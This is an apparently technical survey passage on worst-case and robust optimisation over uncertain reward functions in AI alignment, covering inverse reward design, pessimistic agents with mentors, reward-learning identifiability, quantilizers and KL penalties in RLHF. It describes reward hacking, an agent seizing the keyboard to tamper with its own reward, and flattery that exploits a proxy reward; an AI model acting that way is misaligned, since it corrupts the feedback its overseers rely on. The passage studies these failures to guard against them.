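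Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled reward functions from the posterior and had the robot choose the route whose lowest reward across the samples was highest. A robot that maximised average reward could still cross the lava. If lava is as likely to be very good as very bad, its average reward is about 0, so the robot would cross it whenever that saved time.

### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested worst-case optimisation on a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The paper measured failure as the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square.

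In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. It reliably avoided lava and did much better than a robot that optimised the written reward directly.

Another version tests for reward hacking. The robot has two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly in training, but on the test maps the first reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. Because the sensors always agreed in training, a reward based on either one would have produced the same behaviour. Worst-case planning therefore sends the robot to a target both sensors recognise, and a robot planning this way went to the lava less often than one that took its reward literally.

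The hardest version hides the terrain types. The robot sees 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, and has no indicator for lava. The intended rewards are 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned these into a reward function in two ways:

- They fitted a linear function to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The results followed much the same pattern as in the simplest version.
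- They trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels. Every method did worse. The classifier has no label for lava, so it can call a lava square a target before the planner evaluates it.

None of these tests used mistakes made by actual designers. In the simpler versions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picked the written reward function at random. They also used a single model of how designers make mistakes, and left biased or systematic errors for later work.

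### Which minimum, and which zero

The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* shows how much the results depended on details of the planner. One such detail is whether the robot finds the sampled reward function that is worst for the whole route or finds the worst one separately at every step.

Suppose one reward function gives −5 for mud and 5 for sand, and another does the reverse. A route over one square of each is worth 0 under both functions. Taking the minimum at every step gives −10, although neither function penalises both mud and sand. The per-step minimum guards against a combination that is not in the sample, much as a rectangular set does. But it simplifies planning, because the robot can give each square its lowest sampled reward and plan as usual. Taking the minimum over whole routes requires something like the linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire.

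In the tests, the per-step minimum was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that the sampling caused this. Suppose each of three unfamiliar terrains is independently disastrous under 10% of the posterior. In a sample of 50 reward functions, there is a 98% chance that every terrain is disastrous under at least one function, but only a 5% chance that all three are disastrous under the same function. If this explanation is right, the per-step minimum was compensating for a poor sample, and a better sample would reduce its advantage.

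The other detail is the zero point. Adding a constant to a feature throughout the training environment doesn't affect the posterior, but it can change the worst-case plan. If the zero is set at one of two actions, the robot takes that action unless every sampled reward function favours the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three choices:

- **The starting state is worth 0.** The robot tends to stay where it is when the sampled functions disagree, much as Taylor's AI shuts down.
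- **The average behaviour in training is worth 0.** The robot tends to repeat what it did in training. Syed and Schapire's apprentice had a similar zero point, the expert's performance.
- **Each function's zero is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes.** The best routes dominate this sum, so the zero lies close to the best reward available, and the rule resembles minimax regret.

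A small example shows how they can differ. The robot can stay put, take a dirt path or cut across lava. Two sampled reward functions score these options, and the robot's behaviour in training was worth the same as the dirt path under both:

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Lowest, start at 0 | Lowest, training at 0 | Lowest, log-sum at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −9.0 |
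| Dirt path | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Lava shortcut | 9 | −12 | −12 | −11 | −12.3 |

With the first zero point the robot never leaves, and with the other two it takes the dirt path.

The training zero point worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route like the ones it had taken before. They expected the best zero point to vary with the situation, and a robot in an environment quite unlike its training one might do better to stay put. They also used this comparison to choose the planner for the main experiment, which involved the same kinds of task, so the main results probably show the method close to its best.

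### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out a drawback of their own method, which is that a robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They thought the solution was to use the posterior over objectives to ask the designer further questions.

Questions can help only if something close to the true reward function is among the candidates. In Lavaland the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would describe what Alice wanted.

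The same kind of caution can work without a written reward function. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) infers a reward for each terrain from human demonstrations and has the robot avoid terrain whose reward is very uncertain.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended inverse reward design by having the system ask the designer questions. For each question, the designer looks at several reward functions and picks the one that would lead to the best behaviour in the training environment. The system uses the answer to update its posterior over reward functions. But if the training environment contains no lava or gold, the system can't learn the value of either from the answers.

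*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the questions to environments that the agent encounters during deployment. The agent collects these environments in batches. For each batch, it chooses the question it expects to be most informative, and the designer answers that question separately for each environment.

Liampas compared the two methods on 12-by-12 grids. With a single environment, the agent was close to optimal after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward function. With batches of five environments, it identified the function after 30 answers in the basic set-up, and with batches of ten it needed 10. When every new batch introduced features the agent had never seen, it needed about 40.

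An agent of this kind could learn what a pot of gold is worth only after someone had answered questions about a place that contained one. Until then it stuck to very safe routes and earned much less. It sometimes ignored its goal altogether and stayed where the rewards were certain, a problem that Liampas calls "blindness to success".

The planner that did best in these tests used the average reward across the sampled functions minus the variance, rather than the worst case. Subtracting the variance penalises rewards above the average as well as those below it. A square worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability, has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20, while maximin would score it 0. Subtracting the variance can therefore be more cautious than maximin about the pot of gold.

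The number of questions may also be too low for human users. A program that knew the true reward function supplied the answers, occasionally with errors. A person would have to look at lists of weights and work out what behaviour each list would produce.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, studied an idealised agent that, unlike the robot in Lavaland, has no map to plan on and no fixed list of features. Its candidates are *world-models*, which predict the agent's observation and reward after each action, given everything that has happened so far. Each world-model therefore combines a theory of the facts with a theory of the objective.

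The agent updates its posterior over world-models by Bayes' rule. It then admits models from most to least probable until they cover more than a fraction *β* of the posterior, and finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across the admitted models. If five models have posteriors of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%, the agent admits three when *β* is 0.9 and four when *β* is 0.97. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the models share a scale and no disaster can score below 0.

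The agent also has a *mentor*, who may be a person or a policy that people already trust. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards 0.

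Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event *E*, within limits on how hard it is to detect, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

**1 − (1 − *β*) / *w***

where *w* is the prior probability of one particular world-model, which we can call the disaster twin. The twin is identical to the real world until *E* happens, after which every reward is 0 for ever.

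The proof depends on the twin being indistinguishable from the real world before *E* happens, so that the ratio of their posteriors never changes. While the twin is among the admitted models, any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either prefers another action or, if every action scores 0, defers to the mentor. The twin can drop out only if misleading observations greatly reduce the real world's posterior, and the twin's with it. The chance that the real world's posterior ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, and the same reasoning for other fractions gives the formula.

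The method is attractive because nobody has to define *E* or be able to recognise it, but the admitted set has to be enormous. If the twin has a prior of one in a million, reducing the chance of failure to 1% requires a *β* of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor take every action for a long time at the start would help, because it would raise the posteriors of the real world and its twin before the agent took over.

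The theorem assumes that the real world is among the agent's models. The models must also include the twin, so checking whether *E* has happened can't take more computing power than the models are allowed. The mentor may still cause *E*. The theorem covers only actions that make *E* happen immediately. Taking an action that leads to *E* years later is a different event, which may be too complex for the theorem to apply.

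A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of one half, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of *β*. But Cohen and Hutter also proved, under a similar limit on complexity, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, even a beneficial one such as picking up a pot of gold.

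Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about an agent that tampers with its own reward. An operator judges the agent's work and types its reward into a computer. In one world-model, the reward measures the operator's satisfaction, and in another it is whatever number someone types. Both models fit the evidence as long as the operator does the typing. Suppose seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the second model and 0.1 under the first, while doing the work is worth 0.8 under both. An agent that averages over the models, with 90% confidence in the second, values seizing the keyboard at 0.91 and so prefers it to working. An agent that includes both models in its set and uses maximin does the work. Cohen and Hutter don't claim the argument is conclusive, and it requires the first model to be probable enough for the agent to include it.

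The agent needs far too much computation to run except with a very simple class of models. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (2020) adds that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. For a practical version, Cohen imagines replacing the minimum with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model which fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad.

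## Which objectives to admit, and what caution costs

As Cohen and Hutter's agent admits more world-models, it becomes safer but also less likely to do anything its mentor wouldn't do. Every worst-case method involves a similar trade-off, because someone has to decide which objectives to admit.

### What a larger set costs

Adding an objective to the set can never raise a policy's lowest value, so it can never raise the best available guarantee. In the first table, options A, B and C were worth (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 3), and C guaranteed 3. If we add a third objective, under which they are worth 4, 4 and 1, the best guarantee without lotteries falls to 1.

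Leaving objective 3 out keeps the guarantee at 3, but if objective 3 turns out to be right, the agent takes C and gets only 1. The payoff could just as easily have been −1,000, because a guarantee over a set doesn't limit losses under objectives outside it.

Adding a weighted average of listed objectives to the set doesn't change the guarantee, because the average can never be lower than the lowest of them. Leaving out the true objective also does little harm if a listed one is close to it. If the two differ by at most 0.5 for every option, the agent gets at most 0.5 less than its guarantee.

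The most damaging objective to add to the set is the negative of one already in it. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 under both. A plan worth 7 under one is worth −7 under the other, so no plan can have a lowest value above 0, whatever else is in the set. If doing nothing also scores at least 0 under all the other objectives, its lowest value is 0 and no plan can beat it.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

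Evidence about what people want should rule out most opposites. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, but even perfect behaviour doesn't determine one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons. A constant reward function makes all behaviour optimal, rescaling one doesn't change which behaviour is best, and two different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in a given environment. Watching someone in many environments helps only with the third.

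*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the information missing when rewards are inferred from a person's policy. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find, but a randomised policy contains only 40 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Recovering the rewards therefore requires being given one reward for each state, as well as the person's discount factor and what they believe their actions will lead to.

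Comparisons between a chatbot's responses leave similar gaps. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates each response's average reward and how much that reward varies. Adding a constant to all the averages leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and so does multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number. Judgements of whether responses meet two fixed standards remove both ambiguities. They could also supply the common zero and unit that maximin needs, provided the standards mean the same thing under every candidate objective.

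Not all of this ambiguity matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well, and that the consequences depend on what the reward is used for. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures those consequences by the smallest worst-case loss achievable with the available feedback. Suppose the feedback shows only that policy 1 is better than policy 2 by somewhere between 2 and 6. The estimate of the difference with the smallest worst-case error is 4, which could be off by as much as 2, but someone who only needs to choose between the policies can safely pick policy 1 because it is better across the whole range.

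However, the rewards need limits. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, without limits, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so the rule cannot rank them.

### A reward function and its opposite

These methods assume that people choose well, or at least that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns reward functions into behaviour and so contains all the person's skills and biases. Suppose Ana eats cake every afternoon. At least three descriptions fit:

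| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Cake is good | Ana does what is best by her reward function |
| Cake is bad | Ana does what is worst by her reward function |
| Nothing matters | Ana eats cake whatever her reward function is |

Further observation can't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows exactly what Ana would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is just more behaviour, and someone who always does the worst thing would also give the worst answer. Any reward function can fit her behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Behaviour alone therefore leaves every reward function in the set, including all the opposites.

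When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds very little to the program, so simplicity hardly distinguishes "cake is good" from "cake is bad". The simplest descriptions also include empty ones, such as a reward of 1 for whatever Ana does.

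A realistic description is probably much longer. It has to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about opposites and empty descriptions for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short. The claim that realistic descriptions are longer is only a conjecture, supported by informal arguments.

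They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as rational or which rewards are likely, which it can't learn from observation alone. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. Almost anyone would say that Ana likes cake, but a designer has to build in the assumptions that make this answer obvious.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic. People value many things as means to other things, so a system that knows someone values their health can infer that they would value a flu vaccination without seeing them choose one. Such inferences could rule out a great many candidates, but they rely on the normative assumption that people's values fit together rationally.

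A system can also end up with too few objectives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person who has two utility functions and can't compare certain options. If forced to choose, she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. A system designed to infer a single utility function will treat the variation as random error and average it out, although she has made no mistake.

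### Losing half of the attainable value

If the set does contain opposites, minimax regret can't escape the problem either. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures regret as a share of what is at stake:

**proportional regret = (best achievable value − policy's value) / (best achievable value − worst achievable value)**

Proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Adding a constant to an objective, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change these values. Reversing an objective swaps the best and worst policies, so a proportional regret of 0.3 becomes 0.7. A policy's proportional regrets under an objective and its opposite therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

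Turner's "no free lunch" theorem assumes that the set contains an objective and its opposite, that the agent's choices make a difference under them, and that the agent can't learn which is right. A set that lets each state's reward take any value between the same two limits contains such a pair whenever the agent has a meaningful choice to make.

In Turner's example, an agent can move between two states. One candidate objective rewards time in the first state and the other rewards time in the second. Without discounting, the best worst-case policy is to alternate, which loses half of the attainable value under both objectives. The loss can grow with the number of objectives. With ten states and one such objective for each, no policy can guarantee more than a tenth of the attainable value.

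Proportional regret is 1 minus a policy's score when each objective is rescaled so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. Like any such rescaling, it can make the choice of policy depend on options that nobody would take.

The theorem doesn't rule out doing well if someone corrects the agent later. Suppose a supervisor tells the agent its true objective after *t* steps, and until then the agent stays where it can always get back to its starting point within *k* steps. Turner proves that its proportional regret is then at most

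**1 − (discount factor)^(*t* + *k*)**

With a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 steps for each, the loss is at most 18%, even if every possible reward function is a candidate. This bound doesn't help an agent that has to make an irreversible choice before the correction arrives. The result also assumes that the supervisor can switch the agent to any policy and that the agent doesn't resist, which Turner calls optimistic.

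### Five ways to draw the boundary

| Boundary | What it excludes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | Objectives with a low posterior probability | The posterior is wrong, or someone splits a likely objective into many unlikely versions |
| Confidence region | Objectives that make the data too surprising | The model of human behaviour is wrong |
| Known features | Objectives that depend on anything else | The true objective depends on something else |
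| Elicited preferences | Objectives that contradict the person's answers | An answer is mistaken |
| Distance from a reference | Objectives too different from an estimate | The estimate is further from the truth than the limit allows |

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a probability threshold, whereas *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a confidence region. It counts how often an expert takes each action and admits the reward functions that fit at least one policy compatible with those counts at a chosen confidence level.

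Suppose someone turns left 70 times out of 100. At 95% confidence, the true frequency of left turns is between about 61% and 79%. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, left is better than right by between 0.45 and 1.32. If the frequency is still 70% after 10,000 choices, the range narrows to between 0.80 and 0.89. But if this person tends to choose the worse option, left is worse by that amount, and more data only narrows the range around the wrong value.

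In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. If the robot knows nothing else about the weights, the set includes every objective's opposite. A route with feature totals of 3 and 4 then has a worst-case value of −5, while standing still scores 0 if it adds nothing to either total. The robot therefore has to learn about the weights before it can do anything useful, and the paper's questions focus on features that the demonstrations leave unclear. Questions about the weights can't make up for a missing feature. In Stuart Russell's example, an AI whose target is some function of GDP and human survival will never optimise for happiness, whichever function it uses.

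Armbruster and Delage use people's answers to draw the boundary. Their paper *Decision making under uncertainty when preference information is incomplete* (2015) admits every utility function that agrees with a person's choices between lotteries and with general assumptions, such as aversion to risk. This approach is now called *preference-robust optimisation*. The example below sets the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $100 at 1, and shows how each piece of information raises the lowest possible utility of $60:

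| What the agent knows | Lowest utility of $60 |
|---|---|
| More money is never worse | 0 |
| The person is also averse to risk | 0.60 |
| They also prefer $40 to an even chance of $0 or $100 | 0.67 |

Suppose the alternative is a 62% chance of $100, with a utility of 0.62. Maximin chooses the gamble until the person states a preference for $40, then chooses the $60.

Mistaken answers can leave no candidates. If this person later says they prefer the even chance to a certain $45, no risk-averse utility function fits both answers. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) lists measurement errors and wrong answers among the causes of such contradictions. A mistaken answer that fits the others can remove the true utility function without anyone noticing, because there is no contradiction to reveal the error.

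Maximin needs a common scale here too. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) sets one by fixing the utilities of the lowest and highest amounts at 0 and 1. Armbruster and Delage also give a version that uses certainty equivalents.

A designer who has an estimate of the objective can admit every objective within a set distance of it, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. A short enough distance excludes the estimate's opposite. How the designer measures distance also matters. Suppose each reward may differ from its estimate by up to 0.5, and the discounted number of steps is 10. Every policy's worst case is then exactly 5 below its estimated value, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and the agent is no more cautious.

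Limiting the *squares* of the errors instead can make the robot in the earlier example hedge. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 for each step in the workshop and 0.8 in the garden, and the squared errors in these two rewards add up to at most 0.25. Staying in the workshop has an estimated value of 10 and a worst case of 5. Dividing the time equally lowers the estimated value to 9 but raises the worst case to 5.46.

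In AI training, researchers have also drawn the boundary by how closely an objective correlates with the proxy reward.

### Armstrong's case for averaging

All these boundaries matter less if the agent averages over the candidate objectives. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the paper on planners with Mindermann, has argued that it should, because any good reason to expect a minimum to work better than an average can be used to improve the average. For example, a designer who worries that averaging will overlook some disaster can estimate how bad it would be and include objectives that penalise it accordingly.

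Armstrong's example concerns things that might be necessary for anything else to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds. Suppose there are a trillion trillion candidates, exactly one of which is necessary. An averaging agent treats losing any one of them as a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of losing everything, while a maximin agent treats it as losing everything.

Suppose one of the things the objectives value is already gone. The lowest value across the objectives is then 0, however good the rest of the world is. A maximin agent would therefore give up a million units of value, or any larger amount, for a one-in-a-billion chance of restoring the missing thing, as long as a little value was left over, whereas an averaging agent would refuse.

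This is a strong objection to maximin, but not to minimax regret. Refusing the trade has a regret of less than a billionth if only one unit would be left over, whereas accepting it has a regret of almost a million under most of the objectives.

Von Neumann's theorem also gives Armstrong some support, because the maximin policy is a best reply to the least favourable weights, though not always the only one. One reader objected with the example of an opponent who lays a landmine on one of two roads. If the driver thinks each road is equally likely to be mined, the average is the same for both, so the driver might as well always go left. An opponent who discovers this habit will always mine the left road. Tossing a coin limits the risk to one half whatever the opponent does, but averaging gives the driver no reason to toss it.

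Armstrong's method could include a model of the opponent. The driver would then have to work out where the opponent would put the mine in response to each policy, which brings the worst case back into the calculation. So the reply succeeds when someone is choosing the objective, or the facts, to exploit the agent. Usually nobody is, and a person's true objective doesn't change in response to the agent's plans. But a powerful search for high-scoring plans can have a similar effect, because it tends to find the plans whose value the proxy overestimates most.

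*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an essay responding to Armstrong, raises another difficulty. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.) An objective's weight determines how an averaging agent trades it off against others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the resources. If the agent gives 50% weight each to making paperclips and making staples, it may put everything into whichever takes fewer resources to make. A maximin agent would make some of both. More generally, if the true objective has a weight below one half, an averaging agent may push it as low as possible for the sake of the others.

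Armstrong replied that this happens only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing something important does much more harm than gaining more of something else does good, the average will tend to protect it. Armstrong also agreed that the true objective has to be among those averaged, and proposed making the set so large that nobody need worry about having missed it. This usually works with an average, because a very unlikely objective has little influence unless its stakes are enormous. But taking the minimum over such a large set would probably lead to paralysis.

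### Optimising less when less is known

In most of these methods, the designer fixes the set of candidate objectives before the agent chooses a policy. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, lets the set grow as the agent optimises harder. The proposal builds on the *quantilizer*, an agent that ranks ordinary policies, such as those a person might follow, by a proxy for the true objective and then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

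This makes no policy more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among ordinary policies. If the proxy is wrong by an average of *k* across ordinary policies, its average error for the quantilizer is therefore at most *k*/*q*. Suppose the proxy values of ordinary policies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, true values also lie between 0 and 1, and *k* is 0.01:

| Fraction sampled | Average proxy value | Guaranteed average true value |
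|---|---|---|
| All policies | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| Top 50% | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| Top 14% | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Top 5% | 0.975 | 0.775 |
| Top 1% | 0.995 | 0 |

The guarantee is highest when the agent samples from about the top 14%. If it samples from a smaller fraction, the possible error grows faster than the proxy value. With a proxy 100 times as accurate, the agent could sample from the top 1.4% and guarantee 0.986. The agent also avoids paralysis, because it can always fall back on ordinary behaviour, which guarantees 0.49 with the original proxy.

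Taylor had already proved a result of this kind for a limit on average error. Gillen's version uses a probability distribution over utility functions instead of a single proxy. It starts from a limit on how surprising the true utility function is on average for ordinary policies, and loosens that limit as *q* falls. The agent admits every utility function within the loosened limit and applies maximin. The result is often a quantilizer, but the agent may also avoid the highest-ranked policies if their estimated values are too uncertain.

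The method depends on a good limit on the error. Developers can estimate one from examples kept out of training, but purely theoretical limits are often loose. Gillen cites one that guarantees an error of no more than about 16% for a program that recognises handwritten digits, when the actual error is about 1.8%. In the simple model above, overstating *k* by the same factor would make the agent sample from a fraction three times as large as necessary.

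Planning one step at a time can also undermine the guarantee. If an agent picks each of 20 independent actions from the top half, only about one in a million ordinary plans would do the same. Gillen suggests making each choice depend on the earlier ones, so that the limit applies to the whole plan, but has tested this only on toy examples. Gillen also acknowledges that developers will be tempted to let the agent optimise a little harder, and that a quantilizer might build a successor that optimises without any limit.

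People label how good each outcome was in the examples used to measure the error. The limit therefore applies to the true objective only if their labels reflect it, which is another normative assumption.

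## Worst-case rewards in training AI systems, 2019–2026

Quantilizers limit reward hacking by staying close to ordinary behaviour, and developers who train chatbots with RLHF do something similar. They subtract from the proxy reward a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. Maximising this penalised reward is equivalent to applying maximin to a particular set of reward functions, even though the penalty involves only one reward function.

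### The worst case inside a common penalty

The usual training objective is

**expected proxy reward − *β* × KL divergence from the reference policy**

Here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the new policy's responses, and *β* sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy.

Let *r* be the proxy reward and *r*′ any other reward function. Admit *r*′ to the set if

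**the reference policy's average of exp((*r* − *r*′)/*β*) is at most 1**

The training objective then equals the lowest expected value of *r*′ across this set. To prove it, write *π* and *π*₀ for the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to a response, and define *q* = *π*₀ × exp((*r* − *r*′)/*β*). The condition for admission says that the values of *q* add up to at most 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

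***r*′ = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*π*₀) + *β* log(*π*/*q*)**

When we average over the new policy's responses, the first two terms on the right become the training objective. The third can't be negative, because the values of *q* add up to at most 1, and it is zero when *q* equals *π*. So the average under any admitted reward function is at least the training objective, and one admitted function gives exactly that value.

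Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved this for a bonus for randomness, which corresponds to a reference policy that makes every action equally likely. They built on Grünwald and Dawid's analysis of a game between a Decision Maker and Nature. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the sets for KL penalties and a wider family of penalties.

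Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. The proxy scores them at 1 and 3, and *β* is 1:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Flattering answer 45% of the time | 1.90 | 0.41 | 1.49 |
| Flattering answer every time | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.70 |

The second policy has the highest worst-case score of any policy. The allowed reward function under which it does worst scores both answers at 1.49, so shifting towards either answer would not raise the policy's score under that function.

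### Which reward functions the penalty covers

Because exp(*x*) is never less than 1 + *x*, the reference policy's average reward under any reward function in the set is at least as high as its average under the proxy. The penalty therefore protects against a proxy that overrates new behaviour, but not against one that overrates the model's existing behaviour.

There is also a limit on how far any one response can fall. If its reference probability is *p*, an admitted reward function can score it at most *β* log(1/*p*) below the proxy. With *β* at 1, that is 2.3 for a response with a probability of 10% and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. If the proxy overrates the rarer response by 100, the true objective is outside the set. Meanwhile the set includes every reward function that is never lower than the proxy, even one that rates gibberish as a masterpiece. (These do no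 harm, since they never determine the minimum.)

Researchers derived this set of reward functions from the penalty rather than choosing the functions for their plausibility. The set's boundary depends on *β* and the reference policy, not on how much evidence supports each score. A response whose score rests on thousands of comparisons therefore gets the same allowance for error as an equally likely response that nobody has judged.

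The choice of zero point also caused some confusion here. The smallest example in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) has two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. The set contains the reward functions *r* − log *q*, where *q* can be any policy. These are all higher than the original rewards, and the best guarantee is 2.31, more than either action really earns. Eysenbach and Levine warned that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by replacing the randomness bonus with a KL penalty. The bonus and the penalty differ only by a constant, which is log 2 for two actions. Subtracting this constant from every reward function brings the original one into the set and lowers the guarantee to 1.62.

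For an agent that takes many steps, the proof still works if the condition for admission to the set holds separately in every state. The 2021 paper uses a looser condition, which limits only the average change over the states the policy visits. The set then depends on the policy, and an adversary can make its largest changes in the states the agent visits most.

### The lowest of several reward models

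One method is to train several reward models and optimise the lowest of their scores. Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Later that year, *Helping or Herding?*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members tend to share errors. If every member has learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, the lowest score will also favour longer answers.

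The members also disagree in ways that don't matter. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the median variance of the better response's score was 4.44, a standard deviation of about 2 points, but the median variance of the gap between the better and worse responses' scores was only 0.01. On chat prompts, the two variances were 3.81 and 1.38.

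Much of the disagreement was therefore about the zero point, with a model scoring both responses high or both low. If one model scores everything 3 points lower than the others, its score will be the minimum for nearly every response.

Banerjee and colleagues instead use disagreement to restrict changes that depend on uncertain rewards. In a simulation with three options, the agent started by choosing each a third of the time and then optimised noisy estimates of their rewards. If it ignored how noisy each estimate was, it had a 39% chance of ending up worse than it started. Taking the noise into account reduced this to 0.15%. This is closely related to maximin, because the estimated gain minus a multiple of its standard deviation is the lowest gain over an ellipsoid of reward functions around the estimate. Unlike the set behind the KL penalty, the ellipsoid is wide where the evidence is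 weak. However, the method assumes that the errors average out to zero, so it can't detect an error that all the models share.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces rewards where an agent's value estimates disagree with one another or where human ratings do. Reward hacking fell by up to 93.6% in simulations, but the ratings came from synthetic annotators.

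### An adversary that has to fit the data

An ensemble contains only the reward models that someone happened to train. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, instead let Nature pick any reward function from a broad class, at a price. Leaving out a term that favours varied responses, Nature minimises

**the policy's gain over a baseline + the cost of fitting people's comparisons badly**

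Without the baseline, Nature could lower every reward by the same amount with no penalty. Rashidinejad and Tian suggest using the responses people preferred in the data as the baseline, which gives all the reward functions a common zero point.

Suppose response A beat the baseline in 70 of 100 comparisons, while response C won its only comparison. A reward model that fits only these data puts A about 0.85 above the baseline and C as high as it can go. In the worst-case version, nature chooses the reward function that minimises a response's reward plus a penalty. The penalty is the loss of log-likelihood, which measures how much less probable the observed results are under that reward function than under the best-fitting one. Lowering C to 3 below the baseline adds a penalty of about 3.05, because C would then have had a 5% chance of winning. The total is only 0.05, and nature can bring it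 closer to zero by lowering C further. Lowering A much would make the 100 results far less probable, so nature's lowest total for A is 0.82, and the cautious policy prefers A.

Chance results like C's win are common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time. Rashidinejad and Tian construct cases in which several standard methods have about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, because of one lucky win by a poor response. Keeping the model close to the reference policy does not prevent this. Their method, POWER, finds the best available policy in the same example, and in general it competes with the best policy that the data cover well.

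Swapping the maximum and the minimum reduces the problem to an ordinary training loss plus a term that makes the preferred responses more likely, so the adversary does not need to be a separate program.

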